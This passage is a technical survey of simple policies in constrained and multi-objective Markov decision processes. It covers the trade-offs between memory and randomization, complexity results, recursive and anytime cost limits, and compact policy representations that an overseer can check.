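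In one example, an agent tries to visit two places. The most balanced deterministic, memoryless policy reaches each with probability 0.7. If the agent can remember whether it has already been in a certain state, it can reach the first place for certain and the second with probability 0.8. If it can also toss a weighted coin on its first visit to that state, it can reach each place with probability 0.83. When utility is the smaller of the two probabilities, memory adds 0.1 and the coin adds another 0.03.

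Banning randomization can also increase the memory an agent needs. In another of their examples, the agent can go straight to place 1 or try for place 2. Each try succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent must end at place 1 with probability 1/1,024 and at place 2 otherwise. A deterministic agent must go to place 1 only after ten failed tries for place 2, so it needs enough memory to count them. A randomizing agent can get the same result without memory by choosing place 1 with probability 1/2,047 before every try.

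Sometimes no simple policy meets the requirement. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that must keep a process concentrated in a few states. They measure concentration by entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely. In an example with four states, the entropy must never exceed 1.092. The agent can stay within this limit by picking one of its two actions with probability 7/10, but not by always picking the same action.

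### Finding the best simple policy

It can be harder to find the best simple policy than the best policy of any kind. Suppose a process moves at random to one of four states, with probabilities 3/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24. In each state, the agent chooses goal 1 or goal 2, and it must achieve each goal with probability at least ½. An agent can do this by flipping a fair coin to choose the goal. A deterministic agent would need a group of states whose probabilities add up to exactly 12/24, and no such group exists. The best it can do is 11/24 for one goal and 13/24 for the other.

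Four states give only 16 combinations to try, but the number doubles with each new state. Delgrange and colleagues used this construction to prove that deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can achieve given averages is NP-complete, even with two goals. If the agent may use memory and randomization, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of goals.

Their algorithm turns the search into a *mixed integer linear program*, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action in each state has an unknown that is 1 if the policy uses the action and 0 if not, and exactly one of these must be 1 in each state. Other conditions determine the average rewards. To allow K memory states, the algorithm makes K copies of every environment state and lets the agent choose which copy to enter next. A memoryless policy on the copies is then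 a policy with K memory states on the original problem.

The tests covered 13 problems from scheduling, planning and communication protocols. For memoryless policies, the algorithm mapped the best trade-offs to within 1% of each goal's range in under two hours on the smaller versions of 12 of the 13 problems. Problem size was a poor guide to running time. A drone problem with about 400,000 states took 59 minutes, while a job-scheduling problem with 117 states took 34. At a precision of 0.1%, the algorithm finished on only two of the 12 larger versions.

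For one of the problems, a polling system, they also compared simple policies with the unrestricted optimum. Adding a single bit of memory that the agent could change only once improved the results noticeably. It did better than adding a record of which goals the agent had reached, although that record would be enough for an optimal policy if the agent could randomize. This is only one problem, so it does not show how much simple policies usually lose.

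*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies, even under limits that must hold at every moment.

### Seven memory states or a coin

Long-run averages can hide bad periods. A company that spends $1,000 a day on average may still go bankrupt during a month at $5,000 a day. In *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024) therefore score every window of consecutive steps and average the scores.

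In their example, an agent moves between two places, A and B, and each window is eight steps long. A step at A adds 1 to the first payoff, and a step at B adds 8 to the second. Both payoffs should average 1 per step. A window's score is the sum of the two distances from 1, or 5 if either payoff is zero, so lower is better. A window with b steps at B, where b is between 1 and 7, has averages of 1 − b/8 and b. Its score is

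b/8 + (b − 1).

The best possible score is 1/8, with one visit to B in every window. To achieve it, the agent must spend exactly seven steps at A between visits, which takes seven memory states.

A deterministic agent with K memory states can count at most K steps at A. It then spends 1/(K + 1) of its time at B, and its average score is 9/(K + 1) − 1. A randomizing agent can stay longer by moving from each memory state to the next only with some probability at each step. The table shows the average scores, using the best probability for each memory size:

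| Memory states | Deterministic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Other randomized policies may do better still. Banning randomization more than doubles the score (lower is better) with one memory state, barely raises it with six, and doesn't raise it with seven. An overseer who wants a deterministic policy should therefore allow the agent enough memory. The randomized policies also have a weakness that the average doesn't show. With one memory state, about 9% of windows contain no visit to B, while every deterministic policy in the table visits B in every window.

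Klaška and colleagues also tested an algorithm that gradually improves randomized policies. They ran it 500 times on each of 100 problems whose optimal policies need at most five memory states. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible score, the best run on every problem was within 0.1 of the optimum, but only 27% of all runs came that close. For the problems that need three memory states, the algorithm found an optimal policy only when it was allowed five, so a tight limit on memory can also make a good policy harder to find.

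### Changing the goal instead of the policy

A designer can sometimes remove the need for a randomized policy by making a limit apply throughout the run. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only part of the state. In its example, a rover can take tunnel A for a reward of 12 or tunnel B for a reward of 10, and its expected damage must not exceed 5. If the rover heads for A, it gets more information about the ground from a sensor, which raises its expected damage to 8 half the time and lowers it to 2 otherwise.

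The average damage in A is 5, so under an ordinary limit the rover always takes A, even when it expects damage of 8. A *recursive* limit requires that, after every possible history, the damage expected so far plus the damage still expected is at most 5. This rules out A, so the rover takes B and gives up 2 of the 12 points. The recursive limit also avoids the inconsistency in Haviv's example, because it gives the rover no reason to change its plan partway through.

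Ho and colleagues proved that some optimal policy is deterministic under a recursive limit, provided at least one policy meets the limit after every history it can lead to. Their model has finitely many states, actions and observations, discounted rewards, and nonnegative costs. Suppose a policy chooses randomly between two actions. The limit must hold after either choice, so each action meets it on its own, and the agent can always take the one with the higher expected reward. Under an ordinary limit, one action might exceed the limit while the other makes up for it.

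The agent still needs memory to track how much of the limit remains. It also can't offset high use in one run with low use in another. For example, the machine can make 10 parts an hour at 8 kilowatts or 4 parts an hour at 2 kilowatts, and may average at most 4 kilowatts. In a one-hour job, it makes 6 parts on average if it chooses its speed by lottery, but a recursive limit forces it to run slowly and make 4. In a three-hour job with a total limit of 12 kilowatt-hours, it can run fast for one hour and slowly for two. It then makes 18 parts, which equals the best lottery's average, so the recursive limit doesn't reduce output.

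Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with one for ordinary limits on six problems:

| Problem | Reward, ordinary limit | Runs that broke the recursive limit | Reward, recursive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover example | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
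| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

The paper's own algorithm never broke the recursive limit, but some of its losses are due to the algorithm and not the limit. On the tiger problem, it scored −1.4 against the other algorithm's 1.90 even when the limit was too loose to matter. On the tunnels and small rock-sampling problems, the two algorithms did equally well with a loose limit, so the losses of 36% and 37% there under the stricter limit are better evidence of how much that limit lowers performance.

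A recursive limit applies to expected costs, so a single run can still exceed it through bad luck. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a budget that no run may exceed at any moment. Here too, some optimal policy is deterministic if the agent tracks its total cost so far. Finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, but they give efficient approximate methods that work when the costs are not too large and the agent may exceed the budget very slightly.

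### What counts as simple

An overseer who limits the number of memory states may reject policies that are easy to understand. Randour gives the example of an agent that must repeat one action N times, do something else once, and start again. This policy needs N + 1 memory states if each is written out separately, but an engineer would use a single counter. The same limit would accept a policy that prescribes an unrelated action in each of a million environment states, as long as it is memoryless, because every memoryless policy has only one memory state.

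Randour surveys other ways to write policies down, which differ in what they offer a human reader:

| Form | What a reader gains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A short series of tests that leads to each action | Mostly used for memoryless policies; a small tree may need complicated tests |
| Machine with counters | A compact policy whose internal logic is visible | Theory is still at an early stage |
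| Program | Something close to ordinary code | Tied to the format in which the problem was written |
| Neural network | Strong performance, but little insight | Hard to interpret and verify |

Suppose an agent must reach the center of a grid that extends 100 squares from the center in each direction. A table listing the agent's action in every square has 201² = 40,401 entries. A decision tree can represent the same policy with a few tests: if the agent is right of center, go left; if it is left of center, go right; otherwise, move up or down toward the center. The same tree works for a grid of any size.

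The policy "serve the goal with the smallest total" is just as short, although with three goals and 30 steps it may have to distinguish 27 million combinations of totals. Its short description makes it easy to explain and replay. But the number of combinations still matters if the overseer has to prove that the policy is optimal or test it by sampling. An overseer may therefore need to limit both the length of the description and the size of the record.

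### Keeping a coarser record

The agent can often shrink its record of accumulated reward without losing any utility. If utility equals the smallest of the goals' totals, adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which action is best, so the agent needs only the differences between totals. With three goals and totals from 0 to 300, this reduces 27,270,901 combinations to 270,901. If utility stops changing once a total passes some point, the agent can stop counting there. In an example from Klaška and colleagues, a five-step window fails once its total exceeds 25, so their algorithm records every higher total as 26.

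Rounding saves more memory but can lose a lot of utility. The agent from the earlier example adds (4, 0) or (0, 4) at each of 200 steps, and its utility is the first total, capped at 100, plus half the second. It should switch to (0, 4) when the first total reaches 100. It can ignore the second total, because each point in it is always worth the same. An exact record of the first total, up to 100, has 26 possible values.

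Now suppose the agent stores this total only in tens and rounds it after every step:

| Record of the first total | Possible values | Switches after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact up to 100 | 26 | 25 steps | 450 |
| Tens, always rounded up | 11 | 10 steps | 420 |
| Tens, always rounded down | 11 | Never | 100 |
| Tens, rounded up with probability 0.4 | 11 | 25 steps on average | About 440 |

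If the agent always rounds down, each 4 becomes 0 and the record stays at zero. Peng and colleagues' method also rounds down, which is one reason their guarantee requires such a fine grid. Random rounding avoids this bias because each step has a 40% chance of adding 10 and otherwise adds nothing, but the overseer must then also check the random draws.

With a single total, rounding to tens saves only 15 values. With three totals between 0 and 300, the same rounding reduces 27 million combinations to 31³ = 29,791, so a loss of a few percent may be worth accepting. If the agent rounds, the declared policy must include the rounding rule so that the overseer can replay the log correctly.
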